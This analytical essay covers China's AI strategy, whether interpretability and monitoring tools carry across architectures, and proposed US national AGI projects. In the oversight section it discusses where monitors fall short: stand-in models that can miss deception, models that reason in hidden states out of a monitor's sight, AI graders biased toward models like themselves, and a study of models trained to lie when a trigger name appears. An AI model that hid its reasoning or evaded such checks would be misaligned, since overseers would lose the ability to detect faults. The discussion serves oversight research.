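China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its main AI plan in July 2017, a month after Google's researchers introduced the transformer. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, quotes the plan's call for "data-driven" theories of general AI and for systems that generalize well and are easy to explain. The planners also recommended brain-inspired AI as a path to general AI, according to *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

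Several levels of government and industry have since divided up the work.

| Level | What it mainly decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| National government | Priorities, target dates, standards, rules | The 2017 plan; the "AI+" policy of August 2025, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| Cities and provinces | Subsidies, investment funds, shared computing centers | Programs in Beijing, Shanghai and Anhui |
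| State-backed laboratories | Their own research methods | The Chinese Academy of Sciences; the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence |
| Private companies | The design of their models | DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance |

Johnson argues that AGI is now an explicit goal of national policy. The consultancy Sinolytics counters that the central government has never formally adopted that goal and that the 2017 plan lists AGI theory only as a subject for exploratory research. Part of the disagreement comes from translation. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that the Chinese term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. A province that holds a "general AI" competition for local businesses may just want better chatbots. The passages Johnson quotes from the 2025 policy are about AI agents and an "intelligent economy", so Sinolytics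 seems more accurate about what the government has promised.

City governments are more specific. In May 2023, Beijing issued measures with five items on AI technology. Four covered algorithms, training data, testing, and basic software and hardware for large models. The fifth called for "exploring new paths" to general AI, including brain-inspired AI and embodied AI, which learns by acting through a robot or a simulated body. Shanghai's 2025 program also named several kinds of AI. Neither city prescribed a method as narrowly as Japan's ministry had.

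### Scientists who doubt language models

Hannas and colleagues argue that state direction has made Chinese research more diverse than American research. In the United States, they write, companies with a financial interest in language models have created a "monoculture" and would be badly placed if that approach failed. They quote about a dozen prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI. For example, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is building a system from spiking neural networks, whose artificial neurons send timed pulses as brain cells do. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, the academy's vice president, said China must explore general AI "in multiple ways".

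Some of these doubts are milder than they sound. Tang Jie, who founded the language model company Zhipu, wants to add to language models rather than abandon them. He thinks AI needs contact with the physical world to reach human level, but also that making models larger "still has a long way to go".

CSET also searched for Chinese research papers on the weaknesses of language models and found 78 documents. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic, and another reviewer picked 24 of the rest as good examples. This shows that such research exists but not how common it is, and CSET did not run the same search for American papers. Some of the 24 are about improving language models, for instance by adapting them to specialist subjects. The scientist Zhu Songchun is an author of six of the 24.

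CSET's comparison with solar panels is also weak. China came to dominate that industry after its government invested early, and Hannas and colleagues suggest that China could repeat the success with other forms of AI. But solar panels already worked, and Chinese manufacturers mainly had to make them better and cheaper. Nobody knows whether brain-inspired AI will reach general intelligence. The report's claim that language models lack any real mechanism for reasoning is also harder to defend after the mathematical results of late 2026.

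### Zhu Songchun's institute

Zhu has made the most determined attempt to build something else. He returned to China in 2020 after 28 years in the United States, where he researched computer vision at the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city of Beijing and the national science and education ministries support it. According to CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, it has room for 1,000 staff and had recruited about 30 leading scientists trained at American and British universities.

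Zhu calls his method "small data, big task", in contrast to language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of data for one small task, predicting the next token. He wants an agent that learns from much less data and handles an open-ended range of tasks, including some it sets for itself. BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Toward General Artificial Intelligence", 2026) describes an agent with two parts, one representing how the physical and social world works and the other representing what the agent values. For example, an agent that values a tidy room and knows that spilled water spreads could decide to wipe up a spill without being told.

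In 2024 BIGAI demonstrated TongTong, an AI agent simulated as a little girl in a virtual environment. It combines neural networks, probability and symbolic logic, which BIGAI says makes it easier to explain than a language model. BIGAI also says TongTong has the intelligence of a five- or six-year-old, based on a test of vision, language, reasoning, movement, learning and values. BIGAI designed both the agent and the test, so the result is weak evidence of how TongTong compares with a leading language model.

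The institute's practical results are narrower. It reports trials in more than 20 industries, including a system that recognizes the sound of leaking aluminum at six metal plants with over 90 percent accuracy. DARPA's expert systems were useful in the same narrow way. BIGAI names its government backers in the brochure but gives no total budget. One of its spin-offs has raised more than a billion yuan (about $140 million), and another is developing a chip for BIGAI's kind of AI. The chip is also meant to run transformers and work with the most popular American AI software, presumably because it would otherwise have few customers.

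Zhu's approach is a real alternative in Nelson's sense, because it could succeed even if predicting text turned out to be the wrong foundation. Zhu has asked the government for much more support. *AI proposals at Two Sessions* describes his proposal, as a member of China's national political advisory body, to give AGI the status of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the program that produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite. But he doesn't want the state to fund only his own method. Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, reports him as saying that China should explore several paths at once.

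### Robots with language models for brains

Embodied AI has more official support than Zhu's method. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, CSET, 2025) lists government plans and robot innovation centers in cities from Beijing to Chengdu. In March 2025 the premier included embodied AI in the government's annual work report for the first time. That October the Communist Party's Central Committee set priorities for the 2026–2030 five-year plan and chose embodied AI as one of a handful of technologies to develop faster.

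Much of this work depends on the large AI models it is supposed to hedge against. The first technology listed in the industry ministry's 2023 guidelines for humanoid robots was a robot "brain" based on such models. The neuroscientist Pu Muming, whom CSET quotes in support of embodied AI, also says a language model can serve as the robot's brain. If large models are a dead end, robots that rely on them will probably share their limits, although what the robots learn from physical contact might still be useful.

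The government has other reasons to want robots. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a growing labor shortage, rising wages and a wish to keep whole industries in the country. The city of Beijing's plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for about 10,000 robots, more than 100 key technologies and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. As with ICOT's speed target, the city could meet all of these goals without finding out whether its approach leads to AGI. Hannas and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of this research will bring AGI closer and how much will just produce better robots.

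### What the leading companies build

DeepSeek, a private company that began inside a hedge fund, makes some of China's best-known models. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a setup guide from an open-source software project, describes the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4 model as a mixture of experts with 284 billion adjustable numbers, of which the model uses about 13 billion for each token. DeepSeek has modified the attention step so that the model can handle texts of a million tokens. These significant improvements are variations on the transformer, and American companies have been working on similar ones.

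Private investors have put far more money into AI than the government has set aside for unusual ideas. Beijing Municipal Government's *中关村科学城加快建设具有全球影响力人工智能产业高地的若干措施*, draft measures for the city's main technology district, would provide up to 300 million yuan a year for breakthrough technologies such as new model architectures and brain-inspired AI. AI companies in the city raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026). That is over 300 times the district's annual limit. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because other public programs also fund alternatives and not all the private money went to language models. Still, the district's budget would cover only ten projects a year at the maximum grant of 30 million yuan.

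DeepSeek has kept releasing large language models, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone had more than 382 million monthly users by mid-2026. These products don't support the sharp break from large models that Chinese commentators sometimes describe. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, says leading researchers and companies are "quietly abandoning" the belief that larger models will keep improving.

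### The move to Huawei's chips

American export controls have limited China's access to the best chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier. In April 2025 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for AI hardware and software that the country could control itself. The main domestic alternative is Ascend, a family of AI processors from the telecommunications company Huawei. Individual Ascend chips have been weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links more together, including 384 in one of its systems. The draft measures for Beijing's technology district would refund up to half of what a model company spends on Chinese computing power, normally capped at 20 million yuan a year.

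A company can't simply plug in the new chips. AI developers usually write in a general toolkit, which calls on small programs, known as kernels, to do each operation on the chip. Most kernels use Nvidia's own software, CUDA, which does not run on Ascend. To move a model, engineers have to:

1. Replace the kernels with versions written for Ascend.
2. Convert the model's numbers to a format that suits the chip.
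3. Change how they divide the work among processors and memory.
4. Check that the model still gives equally good answers at an acceptable speed.

To run DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, users following the vLLM guide for Ascend install a separate version of the software, download converted weights and apply settings specific to Huawei's machines. The standard weights are stored in a mix of four-bit and eight-bit numbers, while the Ascend weights use eight bits.

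Specialists can do this quickly when the chipmaker helps. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* reports that Huawei demonstrated support for V4 on the day of its release, while some of Nvidia's own software at first ran the model badly. The vLLM guide is public, so later users don't have to work out the steps themselves.

Huawei's demonstration involved answering users' requests, which is easier than training a model. In training, thousands of chips may have to exchange results for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest. A chip that runs a finished model well may therefore be less suitable for training the next one.

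The subsidy resembles the early support that Arthur thought a government should give to a design it favored, since each company that adopts Ascend chips helps improve their software for the next. The government has a good reason to pay for this even if the chips are slower, because a foreign government cannot cut off the supply. The Soviet Union copied IBM's design to get IBM's software, whereas China is paying to rewrite software so it can do without an American supplier.

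This is still the most likely place for lock-in. DeepSeek's models run on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, so it can still change suppliers. If Chinese developers stopped maintaining their Nvidia versions, going back would take years of work and would embarrass the officials who had promised self-reliance. The result would probably be a long delay rather than a dead end, because Ascend can run the same kinds of models. Moving to Ascend would also do little to broaden the range of approaches. Its chips are built for the same large blocks of arithmetic as Nvidia's, so they don't especially suit Zeng's spiking networks, and a company short of computing power has less to spare for experiments.

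### Does local competition correct mistakes?

Competition between regions could in principle make up for bad choices by the central government. A scientist turned down by one city can try another, much as American researchers went from DARPA to the army. Beijing has also set up a 15-year fund of up to 100 billion yuan for AI and robotics (Zhang, 2025, *Beijing Sets Up USD13.7 Billion Fund to Invest in AI, Robotics Startups*). A fund that lasts this long could support ideas that take a long time to work.

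In practice, local governments often back the same technology. After the premier endorsed embodied AI, reporters found that about ten provinces and cities had put it or robots into their own work reports. The new innovation centers compete, and their methods vary somewhat. For instance, the one in Chengdu runs its robot on several small models instead of one large model that needs a distant data center. This competition may show which city builds the best robot, but all of them will have backed the wrong technology if embodied AI disappoints.

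Private companies have changed the country's direction more than the regions have. According to Johnson, DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025, was the first Chinese model that many people considered close to the best American ones. A few months later, Xi held his first Politburo study session on AI in nearly seven years and urged the country to seize the advantage. The government could build on DeepSeek's success without reversing its policy, because it had never prescribed a rival design. This shows an advantage of leaving the architecture open, but it doesn't show that the state can abandon an approach that is failing.

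### Criticism and safety testing

Chinese scientists can criticize the country's technical choices in public. In a speech at a major technology forum, Zhu said the AI sector was exciting on the surface but "chaotic" in substance, according to the China Media Project. Unlike Weinberg, he kept his post. But Zhu and the scientists CSET quotes were arguing for different ways to reach AGI, so their freedom to speak is little evidence that they could object to the goal itself or to how the government uses the technology.

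Zhu's method also shows how a state's idea of safety can differ from the public's. He wants to build values into the system instead of correcting a language model's answers afterward. Hannas and colleagues think this appeals to officials partly because language models are hard to censor. An AI that reliably followed the party's values would be safe in the government's view, but not for a citizen the government wanted to silence.

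Safety testing is not clearly independent of the officials who promote the industry. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) says the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it, and a deputy director of the same bureau announced the 100-billion-yuan investment fund. The American AEC had a similar conflict of interest. BIGAI's own safety laboratory took part in a national security exercise in 2024 and advises on AI legislation, so a developer is helping to write the rules. Officials have sometimes narrowed those rules. An early draft of a technical standard for generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as deception and the production of biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard based on it did not.

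Outsiders have one way to bypass these institutions, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models. Anyone with enough computing power can test a published model without asking the company or the government. Zhang Hongjiang, a Chinese computer scientist, said in a panel discussion translated by ChinaTalk that such models are easier to verify and review, and that every model should pass a safety certification before release. But outsiders can test a model only after its release, and the company can't recall the copies if they find something dangerous.

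## How a shared architecture affects inspection and oversight

Outsiders who download a Chinese model can test how it behaves, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. To find out why a model gives an answer, researchers have to look inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools for this and reports that researchers have developed them mostly for transformers that predict the next token. The industry's convergence on one architecture has therefore helped inspection, and a program using a different architecture would have to find out which tools still worked.

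### Tracing one answer

Anthropic's researchers published one of the most detailed inspection methods, attribution graphs, in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how the method works, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. In one example, the model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

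A list of the neurons that were active during this answer would be hard to read, because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The researchers get around this in four steps:

1. They train a second network to imitate the small networks that process each token. Its units, called features, often match a recognizable concept such as Texas, and only about a hundred are active for any token. The stand-in for Haiku had up to 30 million features.
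2. They run the prompt through the stand-in, keep the original model's attention fixed, and add corrections wherever the stand-in's numbers differ from the original's.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they discard the weak ones and group features with similar meanings.
4. They test the resulting diagram on the original model by suppressing or replacing features.

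In the Dallas example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the state to find the capital, although a memorized shortcut from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mostly published the successes. The stand-in may also reach the same answer as the original in a different way. Barez and colleagues warn that an examiner who finds no sign of deception in the stand-in cannot conclude that the original has none. Computing time is another obstacle, since training a stand-in for a model with 9 billion adjustable numbers can take thousands of graphics-processor hours,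 and the leading models are far larger.

The method also depends on the parts of a transformer, so a model without attention would need a different procedure. The stand-in replaces the transformer's small networks, and holding the attention fixed makes the rest of the calculation simple enough to divide into separate contributions. Because the attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved.

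### Reading single neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on individual neurons too early. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, had helped find some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes much of that evidence as a mistake. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, roughly 90 percent of neurons appear to have one main function if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

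The 90 percent figure comes from preliminary checks and depends on what counts as one job. Anthropic's evidence comes from a stricter test. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's calculation as well as what activates it, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron is active for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the word "John" in both cases.

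Neurons matter for oversight because they are already in the model, so nobody has to train a substitute and then check whether it represents the model faithfully. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons as safety tools. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training.

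A model can be hard to inspect even if its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity in the experts of a mixture-of-experts model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. That suggests an examiner could ignore most of the neurons. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

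XCON's engineers could not foresee how 6,200 readable rules would interact. An examiner with 286,000 neurons for a single token has a similar problem on a much larger scale, though AI agents can now do much of the reading. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand whole models toward work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as investigating why a model misbehaved.

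### Do the tools carry over?

Researchers have taken many tools built to inspect transformers and tested them on recurrent models, which keep a running summary of their input and include state-space models such as Mamba. Simple tools usually work, but more detailed ones need rebuilding.

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran one of the tests most relevant to oversight. They trained models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. They then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to look for the correct answer. They trained the probes only on easy questions that mentioned Alice and tested them on hard questions that mentioned Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, one common type of probe scored 0.76 on a Mamba model and 0.69 on a transformer of similar size.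 A related method for flagging the unusual "Bob" cases scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84). The study did not include methods that trace a calculation step by step.

The two architectures also seem to learn similar concepts. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found that most features in Mamba had a close counterpart in a transformer. Both models also used a similar mechanism to continue a pattern from earlier in the text, except that Mamba stored information about each token one position late. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) found no systematic difference, but it compared two very small models, one almost twice the size of the other, so this is weak evidence about commercial models.

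A tool built for transformers may read the wrong part of a model with another architecture, even when both models represent the same concepts. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) adapts a "lens" that translates a model's internal numbers into the words it is close to outputting. If a prompt asks what lies north of the state that contains the Space Needle, the model has to identify Washington before it can answer "Canada". A transformer lens reads the numbers for the current token, but Mamba can also store "Washington" in its running summary of the text.

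Wang and Reid recovered more of these intermediate concepts when they read both places, in at least five of six types of task for every Mamba model they tested. The difference was sometimes large. On arithmetic that required several operations in the right order, the original lens scored 0.46 out of 1 on Mamba-2, and a lens for the summary alone scored 0.80. An examiner who used only the transformer version might wrongly conclude that the model had never represented a concept.

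Tools that change individual steps need more work. Several recurrent models write a grid of numbers into memory for each token. The usual features are lists of numbers and cannot replace a grid, so *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) introduces features with the right shape. In 92 percent of cases in one recurrent model, replacing the model's own entry with a learned feature disturbed the output less than deleting the entry did. The replacement test also worked on Mamba-2, but a formula for predicting the effect of a change did not. Recurrent models therefore differ enough that one new set of tools would not work for all of them.

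Transformers vary as well. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares models with two common versions of attention, a mechanism made up of many parallel units called heads. Interfering with the most influential head changed 43 to 63 percent of answers in models with the older version and 20 percent in models with the newer one. Barez and colleagues describe another difficulty, which arises in mixture-of-experts models. If an examiner changes a number in one layer to see what happens, the model may send a token to different experts in later layers, which makes it hard to tell which change caused the result.

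If a government required only that developers use a transformer, examiners might still be unable to reuse their tools, because they would also need to know the details of the design, which leading companies often keep secret. The blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work on neurons but notes that outsiders do not know whether it applies to unpublished architectures.

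### Reasoning that people can read

One form of inspection, reading a model's chain of thought, needs no special tools. Many leading models write out this series of reasoning steps in ordinary language before they answer, and a person or another AI model can read it for signs of a mistake or a harmful plan. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called this a valuable but fragile opportunity. It had dozens of signatories from competing companies, universities and government institutes.

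The architecture helps explain why the text a model writes while reasoning is informative. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce a token. If a model has 60 layers and can do one step in each, a problem that requires 200 sequential steps forces it to write down intermediate results and read them back. The harder the problem, the more of the work the model has to write down. Korbak and colleagues accept that this record is imperfect, since a model can do easier reasoning without writing it down and may leave out things that influenced its answer.

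Developers could remove this need by designing models that reason in hidden numerical states. In 2024, researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, introduced Coconut, which can feed its internal numbers back into itself without first turning them into a word. Looped models, such as Ouro, pass information through their layers repeatedly. Wang and Reid note that these updates do not appear as separate steps in the text.

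Reasoning in hidden states instead of words is attractive because words carry little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has room for 64,000 bits. The model probably cannot use all of that room, but it no longer has to reduce each step of its reasoning to a word. As a result, people can no longer read the reasoning directly.

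Wang and Reid have also applied their lens to looped transformers and found readable concepts, though looping changed where they had to look for them. Such tools might replace part of what would be lost. But unlike a chain of thought, which contains sentences that a regulator could read, a lens produces scattered words that researchers have to interpret.

Written reasoning can also become less useful for oversight even if the architecture doesn't change. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor each model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding what to train and release.

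A company that follows this advice may lose customers if hidden reasoning is cheaper or more capable. A government that controlled all AI development in its country could remove that pressure by requiring readable reasoning from every developer, unless it feared falling behind a foreign rival.

### Shared tools and shared mistakes

The best argument for a single architecture is that inspection improves with practice. A tool built for one model can help with the next, examiners learn what normal behavior looks like, and an agency can write one set of tests for all models. French inspectors had this advantage when a crack was found in one reactor, because they knew where to look in the others of its series.

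AI has had only part of this benefit. Barez and colleagues write that the field still lacks widely accepted standards for judging whether an interpretability method works, after years of concentrating on transformers. A common design makes such standards possible, but somebody still has to develop them and get access to the models. A state program could do both if it wanted independent examiners to find problems.

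The disadvantage of a shared architecture is that all developers may miss the same problem. If a dangerous behavior depended on why a transformer attends to one token rather than another, attribution graphs could miss it in every company's models. Developers also increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, and the checker may share the faults of the model it is checking.

Two studies from 2025 measured how often this might happen. The first, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel, Struber and colleagues, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy and reflects how much two models' mistakes overlap. The correction is needed because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that each answer 90 percent of questions correctly will give the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, even if they never get the same question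 wrong.

They then asked language models to grade other models' answers. The graders favored models that made mistakes like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score, and the bias remained after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones tended to make more similar mistakes. AI oversight may therefore become less independent as people start to rely on it more.

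*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the excess would occur even among people answering independently.

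Kim and colleagues found that models with the same architecture or developer had more errors in common. But large, accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they had different architectures and developers. This may be because companies train on much of the same text, though the study did not establish the cause.

These results weaken the case against a common architecture, because switching to another would provide less independence than it seems to. They also suggest a downside to the findings about Mamba. If different architectures learn similar concepts, tools made for one are more likely to work on another, but the two are also more likely to make the same mistakes. A government that wanted an independent check on a transformer would probably need a system with different training data or a different method of learning, and some checks that do not rely on AI.

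### Could a state choose a system because it can be checked?

A state that chose an architecture only because it was easy to interpret might end up with something like Japan's logic programs. A less drastic option is to keep the mainstream architecture and change the parts that make it hard to interpret.

There is some evidence that changing a model's architecture can make it easier to inspect. Cammarata took an old image-recognition model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons and retrained it with newer design features, which engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. The model's size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. An earlier experiment with language models was less encouraging. Using a different mathematical function in the neurons raised the share that people could quickly explain from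 35 to 60 percent without hurting performance, but it may have made some of the remaining concepts harder to find.

Britain has tried to develop a way to oversee AI without having to inspect its internals. In 2024 its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program under David "davidad" Dalrymple. The aim is a mathematical guarantee about what an AI system does. People first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and specify which outcomes are acceptable. The AI then proposes an action, along with a proof that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is below a set limit. Much simpler software checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

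For example, an AI might propose which power stations to run tomorrow. The model would describe demand and the capacity of each transmission line, and the specification would require that no line carry more than its limit. The checker could verify the plan without information about how the AI produced it, so the AI could be a transformer, a recurrent network or an architecture not yet invented. A state could therefore require proofs without committing to an architecture.

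ARIA also changed course in late 2025. As general-purpose models improved, it dropped its plan to fund a new organization to develop the machine-learning part of the system, and concentrated on the mathematical tools. That looks sensible, because companies were already spending vastly more on AI models than ARIA could, and few had much reason to pay for the tools. One part of ARIA's overall plan, getting an AI to find difficult proofs, also looks much more realistic than it did at the start, given the machine-checked proofs that AI produced in late 2026.

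The main objections concern the other parts. A proof applies to the mathematical model, and the world may differ from it. In 2021, a valid proof that the emergency cooling pipes in French reactors would hold could still have wrongly assumed that the steel was uncracked. The critic Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody has models detailed enough to support strong guarantees about complicated physical systems such as the human body. Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, and that a written model at least gives outsiders an assumption to challenge.

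Writing the specification may be even harder. Engineers can state the limit of a transmission line as a number, but no one has a formula for whether advice is manipulative or whether a new molecule will harm someone in ten years. A government that accepted only systems proven to meet a specification might get very reliable software for power grids and factories but have no way to approve an AGI.

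## American plans for a national AGI program

As of December 2026, the US government has no program to build AGI. It has a science program that uses AI and a task force that coordinates AI policy. The other plans are a recommendation to Congress, a forecast and a demand.

### What exists and what people have proposed

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It also called for multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) quotes the recommendation and calls an AGI race a "suicide race" because nobody knows how to control the AGI it would produce. Congress has not created the program.

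Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted something similar earlier that year. In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, he expects some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts under contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He doubts that the military would hire everyone itself. His dates have not passed yet, but the companies are still competing hard.

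President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, and Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" that February. But the mission aims to speed up science, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy is connecting its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test ideas.

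The Super Intelligence Force is newer and less clearly defined. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that Trump announced it on October 4, 2026, days after saying that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. Clayton's force includes the Pentagon's chief technology officer and, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), the vice president and the treasury secretary. Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that twelve days after the announcement, the force had started work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents.

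Some on the left have called for outright nationalization. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction controlled by a few oligarchs. When readers took his proposal for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He wants the government to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

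Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers nationalization very unlikely because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions and seizing them would meet strong legal and political opposition. He reads the Defense Production Act mainly as a way to put government orders ahead of other customers'. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control on principle and observes that every major technological revolution produces calls for it.

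| Plan | Status in December 2026 | Who would choose the technical approach | Could rival efforts continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's program | Recommendation | Not settled; the leading companies would get contracts | Probably, if they could still get chips |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Forecast | Leaders of the merged project, under a government chain of command | Not at the frontier; companies could develop civilian uses later |
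| Genesis Mission | Operating | The Energy Department for its own platform, companies for their own models | Yes |
| Super Intelligence Force | Operating | The companies | Yes |
| Ackerman's nationalization | Demand | The government, as the new owner, or managers it appoints | Not as private companies |

### How a single project could settle on one approach

A national project could end up using only transformers without anyone ordering it to. Suppose it collects the leading companies' chips, and its main training run would take six months on all of them. If the director sets aside a quarter of the chips for a different architecture, the main run takes eight months. When several companies owned the chips, each could run its own experiments, and nobody had to approve the total computing time they used. In a single project, the director has to accept the two-month delay, and will probably refuse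 if they think China is three months behind.

The project could also shut out rivals without banning them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of supplies essential to national defense. If the project took enough chips, nobody else could train a leading model. A company like LeCun's, which wants to replace language models, might then need the government's permission to test its idea at full scale. Whether a president could use the act this way without Congress or the courts is disputed.

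The contracts would favor today's leading AI companies, which all build transformers. Their engineers know that design best and would presumably help write the specifications. If the government also wanted demonstrations by fixed dates, the contractors would have a reason to stick to methods they already trusted, as Martin Marietta had when it built DARPA's robot vehicle.

Secrecy would then remove many of the people likely to object. Belfield says protection against foreign spies would involve windowless rooms, a ban on personal devices, intrusive vetting, and often a citizenship requirement. He expects this to slow research and make it harder to hire and keep staff. He also blames secrecy for several Cold War panics, such as the American "missile gap", because few people could check the facts behind them.

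A public promise to beat China would make the program even harder to stop. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI, warns that centralizing development to beat China could make it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even if the American lead had grown. Estimates of China's progress might also be wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that several Manhattan Project scientists later thought mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to work less cautiously.

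### What a government could do better

A single project would at least end the race between American companies. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that it could set one threshold for pausing without a less careful domestic competitor benefiting. The companies' own pauses in 2026 lasted only weeks. A president could order a longer pause, but the order would have to go through a designated person inside the project because she would have the data centers disconnected from outside networks for security.

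That authority is useful only if someone is willing to use it. A president who fears falling behind China faces much the same temptation to press ahead as a chief executive who fears falling behind OpenAI, and the president cannot blame a delay on investors or regulators.

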